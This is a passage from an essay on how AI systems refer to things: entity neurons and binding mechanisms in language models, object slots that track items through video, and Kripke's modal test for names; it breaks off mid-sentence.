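The evidence does not yet show whether a model's representation of Obama is a single item or is spread across the network. Rhee argues that such representations are spread across the network, and that reference does not depend on a single internal link between a word and an object. A speaker who can refer to Paris can recognize it under different descriptions, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this organized set of abilities a referential profile.

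Rhee argues that such a profile can't be a single neuron in a language model, because a finite network has to reuse the same resources for many profiles. On this view, a neuron that affects what a model says about an entity is only one of the "local points of causal exposure" in a larger structure. Rhee applies this to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Rhee thinks the feature let the researchers influence the profile but wasn't the whole profile.

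The argument from limited resources is weaker than it looks. A network can't give everything its own neuron, but Qwen2.5-7B has enough neurons to set aside one for each of several thousand famous people and places, the kind of entities Yona and colleagues studied.

A profile also can't determine a referent by itself, since in Kripke's story most of what people are disposed to say about Gödel fits Schmidt better. Rhee holds that chains of use determine the referent.

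Research on how models recall facts mostly supports the view that recall is distributed. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for a minimal set of layers sufficient to process Merkel's name. To test a set, they replaced the vectors at her name in all the other layers with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those other layers to process her name.

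Llama needed about six steps on average and Qwen about eight, counting the initial word vector, and the layers were often not adjacent. In more than 80% of cases, Hochman and colleagues also found a different set of layers that produced the right answer. They acknowledge that the models may not use these alternatives in normal operation.

They also checked whether the model identified the entity before it retrieved the fact. They copied vectors from the necessary layers into a separate prompt that made the model put the vector's content into words, and looked for the entity's full name. They found it in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. This counts against the idea that the model first explicitly identifies "Angela Merkel" and then looks up her language. But a state could identify her without containing what the model needs to spell out her name, and this method would miss such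 a state.

These results conflict with entity cells less than they first seem to. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts the model stores elsewhere, so one early neuron could start a process that runs through many layers. They also found weaker evidence for the cells in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the models Hochman and colleagues used.

The one-neuron view would gain support if setting an entity's neuron to zero, without reversing its sign, left the model unable to answer any kind of question about the entity, tell it apart from similar ones or recognize it under unrelated names. For example, "Samuel Clemens" should lead to the same neuron as "Mark Twain". The view would also gain support if injection worked at one fixed strength without the average vector.

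Rhee's view predicts that a model can lose one of these abilities and keep another. One intervention might remove a model's ability to answer questions about Obama's family but not his career, while another might leave all the facts in place but make the model confuse him with other presidents. Different names might also give access to different parts of a profile, which would explain why Pythia-12B gave the right occupation for David Guetta but not for his alias, Jack Back. Yona and colleagues tested recall with only two questions per entity, which is too few to tell whether suppressing a neuron removes everything the model has stored about someone or only part of it.

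## How a language model keeps track of individuals within a text

A prompt can mention people the model has stored nothing about. Suppose a prompt contains "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by the question "Who loves pie?" To answer, the model has to link Ann with pie and Pete with jam using the prompt alone, because this Pete and this Ann don't appear anywhere else. It needs more than a record of which words occurred, since "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" has the same words and a different answer. Researchers call this linking "binding", and the question of how a network does it "the binding problem".

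The model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so the links must be in its activations.

### Labels for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of words that belong together. Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1. To say where Bob lives, the model finds the country that has Bob's label. If $e$ is a person, $a$ a country and $k$ the label, the activations at the two words are

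$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms carry which person or country it is, and the $b$ terms carry only which pair it belongs to.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between label 0 and label 1 by averaging over many texts, so that the particular names canceled out. They used this difference to switch the labels on the two countries. If the proposal is right, the model should now put Alice in Thailand. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairings fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. When Feng and Steinhardt switched the labels on the people as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

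Later work found similar labels in longer texts that give several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which, for example, Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. They could read two numbers from the activation at "Berlin", one for the person and one for the kind of fact, both counted in order of introduction. The activations form a grid when plotted in two dimensions, and moving the activation for "Berlin" away from its cell made the model less likely to answer "Berlin". The numbering largely held when Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the people introduced later, so it doesn't simply record a word's position in the text. All the main experiments used machine-written texts, and ordinary prose may be less orderly.

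A binding ID carries no information about who someone is. Alice can have ID 0 in one text and Pete can have it in another. Feng and Steinhardt found that IDs taken from one kind of task also work in others. In this respect, a binding ID is like the $x$ in an algebra problem, which stands for one thing throughout that problem and something else in the next.

### Pointers and addresses

Labels alone don't explain how the model gets from a question to the right word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another, such as a cup, with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

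When the model processes "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup at that word, which Prakash and colleagues call an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same labels to the end of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves a label stored beside it, which means roughly "the second drink". The model then uses this label as a new pointer to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They suggest that models learn this method because they process a story before the question, so it helps to store information in a form that can be used to answer many different questions.

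An interchange intervention gave evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers wrote another version of the story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied the activation at its last token into the run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the answer. But when they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both versions. This makes sense if the activation at that stage carried "the first drink", which is tea in the new version but beer in the original.

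### Position, partner and word

With only two characters, retrieving things by their order works well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it becomes unreliable in longer lists, and that models combine it with two other methods. They separated the methods with pairs of prompts like these:

| | Tim prompt | Ann prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
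| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

All three methods would produce the correct answers, "tea" and "pie". To distinguish between the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the Ann prompt into the run on the Tim prompt, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer. The model's next output then depends on the information in that activation.

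If it encodes a position, that position is "clause 2", because Ann is in the second clause of the Ann prompt. The second clause of the Tim prompt is about Joe, so this positional mechanism gives "jam".

The activation might instead carry the word "Ann", which the model uses to retrieve whatever the prompt pairs with that name. Ann loves ale in the Tim prompt, so this lexical mechanism gives "ale".

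Finally, the activation might carry a pointer to the word "pie" itself. The Tim prompt also contains that word, where it belongs to Pete, so the model answers "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the reflexive mechanism, because the pointer starts at the same word it points back to.

The reflexive mechanism lets the model answer questions like "Who loves tea?" The model reads from left to right and hasn't yet seen "tea" when it processes "Tim", so it can't store "tea" there, and searching for a name with "tea" attached would fail. Instead, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When the model reads "tea" in the question, it retrieves this pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to "Tim".

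The model might have answered "pie" only because the researchers had copied a finished answer, since "pie" is also the correct answer to the Ann prompt. To check, they replaced "pie" in the Ann prompt with "cod", which appears nowhere in the Tim prompt. If the copied activation already contained the answer, the model should have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer seems to have contained a pointer, which failed in the Tim prompt, where there was no "cod" to retrieve.

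Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten of their tasks. The results followed the same pattern throughout. In lists of 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behavior. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right position, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly.

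They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each clause $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms favor. The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest for clauses in the middle. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of only one clause. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior.

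On one task, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as 95% agreement, but it isn't the share of answers the formula got right. On this measure, a uniform guess across all the clauses already scores 0.5, while a formula that always chose the clause at the right position scored only 0.44. Leaving out the reflexive term mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, and leaving out the lexical term mattered most when it came last, as we would expect since information flows only forward.

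### What each mechanism picks out

A positional pointer works like the description "whoever is in the second clause". If someone reorders the clauses, the same pointer retrieves a different person, just as "the red ball on the left" applies to a different ball after the balls switch places. A lexical pointer works like the description "whatever goes with Ann", so it retrieves something different if Ann's tastes change.

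The reflexive mechanism is more like a name. In the example, it retrieved "pie" even though the word had moved to another clause and belonged to someone else. If the word is missing, the mechanism doesn't retrieve another in its place. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the lexical and reflexive pointers depend on, the model relied on position instead, and its answers were scattered around the right clause.

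Still, a reflexive pointer leads to a word, and it isn't tied to one occurrence of that word, because a pointer formed in the Ann prompt could retrieve "pie" from the Tim prompt. This matters when two people share a name. Suppose a text says that Ann the baker loves ale and Ann the pilot loves pie. A pointer that matched only the word "Ann" would fit both women, much as a description of a red ball fits its duplicate. The lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* never repeat a name, so they don't show how a model would handle this. A researcher could add a second Ann to each list and ask for the job of the person who loves pie. If the model answered correctly, the researcher could then scramble the positional information to see whether the model was using it to tell the two women apart.

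Several words can also refer to one person, as when a pronoun refers back to a name. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) asked models to continue sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". They found attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) that link "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". Other heads treat Mary and her sister as a group and make "them" a likely continuation. Replacing the output of these heads with their output for "Mary and her bike" made "them" less likely. No single word in the sentence stands for the two women together, so a model that predicts "them" has to track something other than a word.

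The model also stores information about one person in more than one place. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on texts like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's trait from the activations at the words about Bob, though it was encoded in different directions there than at the words about Alice. The model used the copy at Bob's words to work out who came after Alice, but changing that copy had almost no effect when the question was who is tall. Activations can therefore carry information about Alice that the model uses for one question and barely uses for another.

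Most of these experiments involve facts that don't change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a 2026 paper, points out that research on binding has mostly left out how models update recorded facts. If someone moves an apple from one box to another, the model must change the apple's location while still treating it as the same apple. A label based on order of introduction could do this, since the apple is still the first thing mentioned, but looking up the apple by its box will return the wrong object.

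### Referents that exist only in the text

Linguists noticed long ago that a reader can follow a text without anything outside it. In *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?*, Karttunen (1968) used the term "discourse referent" for something that later words in a text can refer back to. In *Discourse Referents*, he pointed out that a speaker can follow "I have a car" with "It is black", but after "I don't have a car", "it" has nothing to refer to. A discourse referent therefore depends on what the text has introduced, so "I have a car" introduces one even if the speaker is lying.

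Discourse representation theory, which Hans Kamp and Irene Heim developed in the early 1980s, turned this idea into a formal account of meaning. Dai and colleagues compare their grid to it. In this theory, a text about a table made in Australia and a brush designed in France becomes

$$[x, y;\ \text{table}(x),\ \text{brush}(y),\ \text{made in}(x, \text{Australia}),\ \text{designed in}(y, \text{France})]$$

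The text is true if some assignment of real things to $x$ and $y$ meets all the conditions. Landman (1984) explains that the objects talked about are variables, and that these conditions link them to objects in the world. But any Australian table can take the place of $x$, so the model may keep perfect track of "the table" for ten pages without the text being about any particular table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* draws a related distinction between anaphoric pronouns, which depend on an earlier expression, and deictic ones. "He" is anaphoric in "John came in and he sat down" and deictic when someone says it while pointing at a stranger. Binding IDs, lookbacks and the three retrieval mechanisms explain how a model can handle anaphoric pronouns, for which the text contains everything the model needs.

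### From the text to a person

The experiments show that a model can do this kind of pointing without referring to anyone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues filled a template with names and foods, so the Ann who loves ale is no particular person. The model still retrieves "ale" correctly.

Suppose a user types the same sentences about her colleagues. The model's activations are the same as before, but "Ann" refers to a woman in the user's office, because the user is talking about her. If the model answers that Ann loves ale, its answer is about that woman too. The retrieval mechanisms connect the answer to a word in the prompt, and the user's use of the word connects that word to the woman. If retrieval goes wrong and the model answers that Ann loves jam, it has said something false about a real person, whereas in the experiment the same answer would only have failed to match the text.

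It is harder to say whether the internal state at "Ann" is itself about the woman. On Evans's account it plausibly is, because the state gives access to a small, temporary mental file whose information comes from her by way of the user. This is more difficult to explain on a teleosemantic account, since training never involved this Ann and so can't have selected a state for carrying information about her. But training did favor a general method for keeping track of whoever a text is about, and that method could give the same label a new referent in each conversation, much as "here" refers to different places when used by speakers in different locations.

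When a person in the text shares a famous person's name, the temporary file can conflict with what the model has stored about the famous person. Suppose a user writes that her brother, Michael Jordan, loves pie. If Jordan the basketball player has an entity cell, the name may activate it, and the model might reply that her brother has won six championships. That reply would be about her brother, even though the fact came from what the model had stored about the player. A researcher who looked only at the entity cell would mistakenly think the reply was about the player.

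Rhee extends the idea of a referential profile to longer texts, in which objects, properties and relations become organized together. The grid that Dai and colleagues found is a simple example. But a good novel organizes its characters just as thoroughly, so organization alone can't distinguish a text about real people from one about invented people.

If the user is writing a story, there may be no woman for "Ann" to refer to, even though the prompt and the activations are again the same. Philosophers disagree about names in fiction. One view, which García-Carpintero traces to Kripke and Peter van Inwagen, is that the sentences that create a fiction have no content. Another is that names in those sentences refer to fictional characters. García-Carpintero doubts the first view. But even if "Ann" refers to a character, it doesn't refer to a person who eats and drinks.

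Kamp's *Sharing real and fictional reference* (2022) explains how people can share a fictional name. Those who use a name have mental representations of its bearer, and communication connects these into a network, which lets two readers of the same novel think about the same character. Real names have networks too, but theirs lead back to something that exists. According to Koch, a language model joins a chain of use, and a model trained on the novel could belong to Kamp's kind of network in much the same way. Nothing in the model's retrieval of the character's traits would show that the chain ends with an author's invention.

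People usually treat what they read in a novel differently from what they read in a newspaper. Maier (2017), in *Fictional Names in Psychologistic Semantics*, models this by having an assertion update the hearer's beliefs and a fictional statement update a separate imagination component. Language models have something a little like this separation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave three small models texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They found a small set of directions that controls which color the model gives. Directions trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, also worked to a large extent on others, including films, beliefs and the past. The models also represented the context largely separately from the object's identity.

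This could help a model avoid reporting events in a film as news. But "in reality" is only a phrase in these prompts, and a novelist can use it about an invented cup. The tag separates the cup the text presents as real from the one it presents as painted, without connecting either to an actual cup.

Activations can also reveal whether a name is real or made up, at least for the names that researchers have tried. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) predicted this with simple probes in the Pythia models. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) detected the difference in six ways, one using a single neuron, but notes that none of them shows that the model uses the difference. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) found that real names bring up specific facts, while invented ones bring up little more than pieces of the name. The model still predicted a specific height for the invented Mount Silverhorn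 almost as confidently as for Mount Cook.

These comparisons mostly compare real names that the model may have encountered in training with names that researchers made up, so the signal could reflect familiarity rather than existence. The model has never encountered Ann from the user's office, although she is real, and it is very familiar with Sherlock Holmes, who never existed.

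## Object slots that follow a thing through a video

A network that follows a ball through a video has to work out which parts of each new frame belong to the same ball as before. Many video models do this with slots, which are vectors meant to hold the state of one object each. A slot gets its connection to a particular ball from images of that ball, whereas a language model can use names that people have already given to things.

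### How slots divide up an image

The usual method is slot attention, which *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced for single images. An ordinary vision network first turns each small patch of the image into a vector. The slots start as random vectors, which the method then updates in several rounds.

Each round starts by scoring how well every patch matches every slot. If $M_{n,k}$ is the score for patch $n$ and slot $k$, the slot's share of that patch is

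$$A_{n,k} = \frac{e^{M_{n,k}}}{\sum_{j} e^{M_{n,j}}}$$

Each patch's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share of the patch only if others lose some of theirs. Researchers call this competition between slots.

The method then collects the information for each slot. It divides the slot's shares by their total, so that they add up to 1 across the patches, and uses the results as weights in an average of the patches' features $v_n$:

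$$u_k = \sum_n \frac{A_{n,k}}{\sum_m A_{m,k}}\, v_n$$

Finally, a small recurrent network combines $u_k$ with the slot's old state to produce its new state. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds, after which each slot usually covered one object or the background. The network learned to separate objects without being given their locations, because a decoder had to rebuild the image from the slots, with each slot supplying part of it.

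Any slot can hold any object, so slot 3 may hold a ball in one video and a dog in the next. If a slot refers to a particular ball, it does so only for the length of that video. The Obama neuron, by contrast, responds to Obama across different texts.

Later researchers extended the method to video by starting each frame with the slots from the previous one, often after a predictor had adjusted them for expected movement. The slot that held the ball in the previous frame matches the ball's patches best, so it normally gets them again.

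### Why a hidden object loses its slot

This works badly when something moves in front of the ball. Suppose the ball covers patches 1 and 2 of an image that has only three patches, and a box then slides in front of it. The ball's slot might have these shares:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share while the ball is visible | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Share while the box covers it | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
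| Weight in both cases | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Once the box arrives, the slot's shares are ten times smaller because the box's patches match other slots much better. But dividing the shares by their total gives exactly the same weights as before, so the slot receives a full-strength update made almost entirely of the box's features. The recurrent network could in principle keep the old state, but the division hides the drop in shares, which was the clearest sign that it should.

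After a few frames like this, the slot describes the box. When the ball comes out again, its patches no longer match its old slot and may be assigned to another, which is called an identity switch. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot drifts to the hull, and a different slot represents the kayaker afterwards.

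An earlier method, SlotContrast, is meant to prevent such switches by training each slot to resemble itself in the previous frame more than it resembles any other slot. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Occam's Razor* that this assumes a stable one-to-one match between the objects in neighboring frames, which fails when objects disappear and return. A slot could also gradually change from representing a ball to representing a box and still satisfy the training objective fairly well.

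### Leaving the slot alone

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Slot Activation or TSA, is to update a slot only when its object seems to be present. For each slot and frame, a small network estimates an activation $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, using the slot's proposed new state $\tilde{s}_t$ and a summary of its past. The slot then becomes

$$s_t = \alpha\,\tilde{s}_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the slot takes on the new state, and if $\alpha$ is 0, it keeps its old state. To preserve much of the old state over a long absence, $\alpha$ has to be close to 0. At a constant $\alpha$ of 0.1, the state from before the ball disappeared has a weight of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, after 20 frames. At 0.01, it has a weight of 82%.

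The same $\alpha$ reduces the slot's influence on the decoder. Otherwise, the network could still learn to use the hidden ball's slot to help rebuild whatever is visible. Training penalizes high average activation, so the network learns to switch off slots that aren't helping to rebuild the image. This requires no labels for the frames in which an object is hidden.

On OVIS, a collection of crowded real-world videos, TSA scored 36.2 on a 100-point measure of detecting objects and keeping their identities, while the best earlier method scored 8.1. For objects that vanished for more than 20 frames, the scores were 23.7 and 3.7, but TSA also had a large advantage for objects that never disappeared, 36.6 to 7.2. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than keeping track of objects while they are out of sight, such as dividing the scene into objects more accurately.

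### Keeping the look and moving the place

While the ball is out of sight, its color will probably stay the same but its position may change, so freezing the whole slot is too simple. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each slot of 64 numbers into 60 for appearance and 4 for position.

iSEE decides when an object is hidden by comparing its slot's shares, before the division that discards their total, with the highest level that slot reached earlier in the video. If the shares near the object's last location fall below half of that level, iSEE stops updating the object's appearance. It resumes when the shares anywhere in the frame reach at least 90% of that level. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a brief partial glimpse from restarting the updates too early.

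While an object is hidden, a component called the walker updates the object's estimated position. It follows whatever is now visible where the object vanished and moves the estimate by the same amount. If a cone comes down over a ball and slides away with it, the walker can follow the cone. The walker's only training signal is the position at which the slot starts tracking a visible object again.

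Paudel and colleagues tested this on LA-CATER, a benchmark for object permanence, the ability to keep track of a thing that is out of sight. In its computer-generated scenes, geometric objects pass behind one another, and cones cover and carry a target. The target hardly moved during most disappearances, so they used all 145 in which it did move and a sample of 50 in which it didn't. For 183 of these 195, they could score whether the target returned to the slot that had held it before it disappeared.

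With a static camera, iSEE returned the target to its own slot in 158 of 183 cases (86.3%), and SlotContrast did so in 59 (32.2%). When the target disappeared for more than about four seconds, iSEE's rate fell to 77.5% and SlotContrast's to 23.9%.

Most of the gain comes from holding the slot. When Paudel and colleagues added only that mechanism to SlotContrast, its rate rose from 32.2% to 77.6%. The walker contributed little to returns but greatly improved the predicted position of the object while it was hidden. On a 100-point measure of how often that position overlapped the real one, the walker raised the score from 30.1 to 80.9.

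On real driving video from KITTI, iSEE returned cars to their slots after 48.4% of disappearances, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast. These numbers are less reliable because Paudel and colleagues found only 39 suitable disappearances. The percentages match 15 and 9 successes out of 31, so the difference may be only six cars. RAM, a tracker trained on labels that mark which object is which, succeeded 87.1% of the time.

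A slot that returns to the right car has kept referring to the same object, at least according to the benchmark's records. A slot can do this in two ways, which give different results when objects look alike. One failure that Paudel and colleagues report is that a hidden object's slot can attach to a similar object nearby.

### Two balls behind a screen

Suppose a screen comes down in front of two balls lying side by side. Someone behind the screen either swaps the balls or leaves them alone, and then the screen goes up. One tracker matches each ball to the slot with the most similar appearance. Another predicts each ball's position from its path so far, so for balls at rest it predicts the positions they had before the screen came down.

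| Balls | Behind the screen | Tracking by appearance | Tracking by expected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Nothing happens | Right | Right |
| Red and blue | They swap places | Right | Wrong |
| Identical | Nothing happens | No preference | Right |
| Identical | They swap places | No preference | Wrong |

In iSEE, the score for a patch is the sum of an appearance term and a position term. If the patches showing two identical balls have the same appearance features, the appearance terms are equal for any given slot. Only position can then favor one ball over the other:

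$$M_{\text{left}} - M_{\text{right}} = \text{position term}_{\text{left}} - \text{position term}_{\text{right}}$$

The walker received only images of a motionless screen, so it has no information about a swap. The slot that held the left ball will probably end up on whichever ball is now on the left.

A tracker that relies on appearance can also mistake one object for two. If someone paints the red ball blue behind the screen, it is still the same ball, but a tracker that relies on color will treat it as a new one. Zhao and colleagues reserve three quarters of each slot for what they call an object's identity and appearance, and one quarter for its changing state. The identity and appearance part could be exactly the same for two identical balls.

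What makes the ball on the left the same ball as before is its continuous path through space, including the part behind the screen. When that path is in view, a tracker can follow it without using appearance at all. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, state a condition under which this always works. If $d$ is the farthest that any object moves between frames and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two objects, then

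$$2d < \Delta$$

is enough. For example, if identical cups are always at least 10 centimeters apart and move at most 4 centimeters per frame, a cup's next position is within 4 centimeters of its last one. Every other cup is at least 6 centimeters from that spot, so the nearest cup is always the right one. A screen breaks this condition because the balls can travel much farther between the last frame before it comes down and the first frame after it goes up.

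Liu and Lee used this condition to design a shell game, in which a ball is under one of several identical cups that change places in full view. They also found that many clips in an older test of filmed cup games had transparent or distinctive cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set of cup games, but only 31% on clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing would give 33%. It had apparently relied on the cups' appearance to find the ball, rather than tracking their movement.

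Newer models do better. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, found that when Claude Opus 5.5 could reason in text before answering, it got 96% of cup games right with five swaps and 34% with 16. GPT-6 Sol fell only from 84% to 78%, but was close to chance when it had to answer directly.

Ye and colleagues think the difficulty is that each swap has to build on the result of the last, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many such steps. They fine-tuned a small model on the game and trained probes to read the ball's position from its layers. The position first became readable one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and after ten swaps there were no layers left. They then changed the model so that each attention layer could use its own earlier output as the video went on. A probe could now read the position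 after the fourth attention layer throughout 100 swaps, and the model got 91% of the 16-swap cup games right.

The state that the probe reads encodes the ball's location, which is all a game with one ball requires. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues hid up to three balls under three or five cups and asked the model about one of the balls. After 50 swaps the model was still right at least 87% of the time, so it must have kept track of which ball was where.

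### Pointing without describing

Psychologists who study human vision have long distinguished between following a thing and recognizing it. Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman proposed that when people see an object, their visual system opens an "object file", a temporary record that stays with the object as it moves and changes. It resembles a mental file but depends on seeing the object rather than hearing about it. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files because both use one format for any kind of object.

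Pylyshyn's *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (2001) describes an experiment by Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs that supports the idea. Letters appeared briefly in boxes, and the boxes then moved. Seeing a letter usually makes it easier to recognize again soon afterwards, an effect called priming. The priming moved with the letter's box rather than staying where the letter had appeared.

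Pylyshyn thinks something more basic must connect a file to its object. He calls this a visual index and compares it to the word "that". Someone who points at a distant speck and says "What is that?" has picked out a particular thing without knowing what kind of thing it is. According to Pylyshyn, people have about four or five visual indexes, and each stays attached to its object whatever the object's properties are.

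He gives two reasons why descriptions can't do this job alone. Many things in view may fit the same description, and an object remains the same individual even if all its visible properties change. He also cites experiments in which people follow several moving objects among others. The objects are identical, and a brief cue at the start marks the ones to follow (Raftopoulos and Müller, 2002, *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*). Color and shape can't distinguish them, so people must be relying on where the objects have been and how they are moving.

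Raftopoulos and Müller call this individuation, which means treating something as one lasting object. They distinguish it from identification, which means recognizing the object as a house or a ball. In their view, individuation comes first and provides the causal link between a word like "that" and what it refers to. They think this fills a gap in Kripke's account by explaining how a chain of use starts. When parents name a baby in front of them, their visual system has already singled out the baby.

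Slots only partly fit this picture. A slot finds its object in each new frame by comparing its stored state with the features of the patches, so it attaches to whatever matches best. That is closer to satisfying a description than to Pylyshyn's index, which doesn't work through stored properties. iSEE's position numbers are also a stored property, the object's location, though they may look like an index. However, the object itself keeps changing the description. As a visible ball rolls and turns, light from that ball changes the image, which changes the slot. A duplicate in a drawer fits the stored appearance just as well but doesn't change the slot.

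### Which ball the slot is about

In the hidden swap of two identical balls, A and B, if A's slot holds its state while the screen is down, everything the slot has stored about its ball came from A, though the numbers would fit B equally well. On Evans's account, the slot is therefore about A during this time.

When the screen goes up after a swap, the slot attaches to B. The theories disagree about what has happened. For Pylyshyn, an index's connection to its object is purely causal, which rules out misperception. If the slot works like an index, it now refers to B, and this is not an error. A mistake occurs only if another part of the system treats B as the earlier ball, for example when a robot that was supposed to fetch A picks up B.

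A person's object file might hold more than an index does. If she had noticed that A was cracked at the back, she would now expect B to be cracked, and we would naturally say that she had confused two balls. On Evans's account, her file might remain mainly about A for some time. A slot carries over much less information. With TSA, a slot whose activation returns to nearly 1 takes almost all of its state from the latest update, so B may become the main source of its information within a few frames. The slot's reference would then shift as the reference of the name "Madagascar" did, but in less than a second.

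Under teleosemantics, whether the slot refers to A depends on whether training gave it the function of following A. That seems unlikely for the methods that use no labels. If two balls are identical, a decoder can rebuild the image equally well whichever slot holds which ball, and SlotContrast's comparison between frames contains no information about what happened behind the screen. The problem is especially clear with the walker. Paudel and colleagues treat the place where a slot reattaches as the correct answer, reasoning that the stored appearance will bring the slot back to the right object. With identical balls it may bring the slot to the wrong one, and the walker will then learn from that error as if it were a success.

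RAM's training is different because its labels record which object is which before and after a disappearance. In simulated video, the software that generates the scene can supply these labels even for identical balls, because it records whether they swapped. Like the robot rewarded only for the child's own ball, a tracker trained this way would be wrong by the standard it was trained on if it started with A and ended up following B. But the labels wouldn't help it avoid that error. If the balls swapped in half of the videos and stayed in place in the other half, the images would be the same in both cases, and no amount of training could raise the tracker's accuracy above 50%.

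## The modal test for names

A tracker that follows a ball keeps the same referent through changes that actually happen. A name also keeps its referent when people talk about events that never happened, such as Barack Obama losing the 2008 election. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke based a test for names on this feature. The test is modal because it concerns what could have been the case.

### Rigid terms

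Philosophers usually state the idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a rigid designator as a term that designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else.

"Hesperus", a standard example, refers to Venus, which is the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon. But if cosmic dust had hidden Venus, Mars might have been the brightest. With respect to that situation, "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" refers to Mars, while "Hesperus" still refers to Venus.

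Kripke explains the difference with the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs". Everyone agrees that it is true if a certain man was fond of dogs. It correctly describes an imagined situation if that same man is fond of dogs there. Bertrand Russell thought that a name like "Aristotle" abbreviates a description, such as "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Under Russell's analysis, if someone else had been the last great philosopher of antiquity, the truth of the sentence would depend on whether that person was fond of dogs.

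### Could Nixon have failed to be Nixon?

Richard Nixon was the US president in 1970, but someone else could have been, such as Hubert Humphrey, whom he beat in the 1968 election. But nobody other than Nixon could have been Nixon. Nixon might not have been president, and his parents might not have called him "Nixon", but he could not have failed to be Nixon. Kripke concludes that "Nixon" is rigid and "the US president in 1970" is not.

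A set of lecture notes, *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), states the test as a pair of requirements. The object that the term actually refers to has to be *n* in every situation where it exists, and no other object may be *n* in any situation. In modal notation, $\Diamond$ means "possibly" and $\Box$ means "necessarily". If $a$ is the object that the term $n$ actually refers to, and $Ea$ means that $a$ exists, the requirements are

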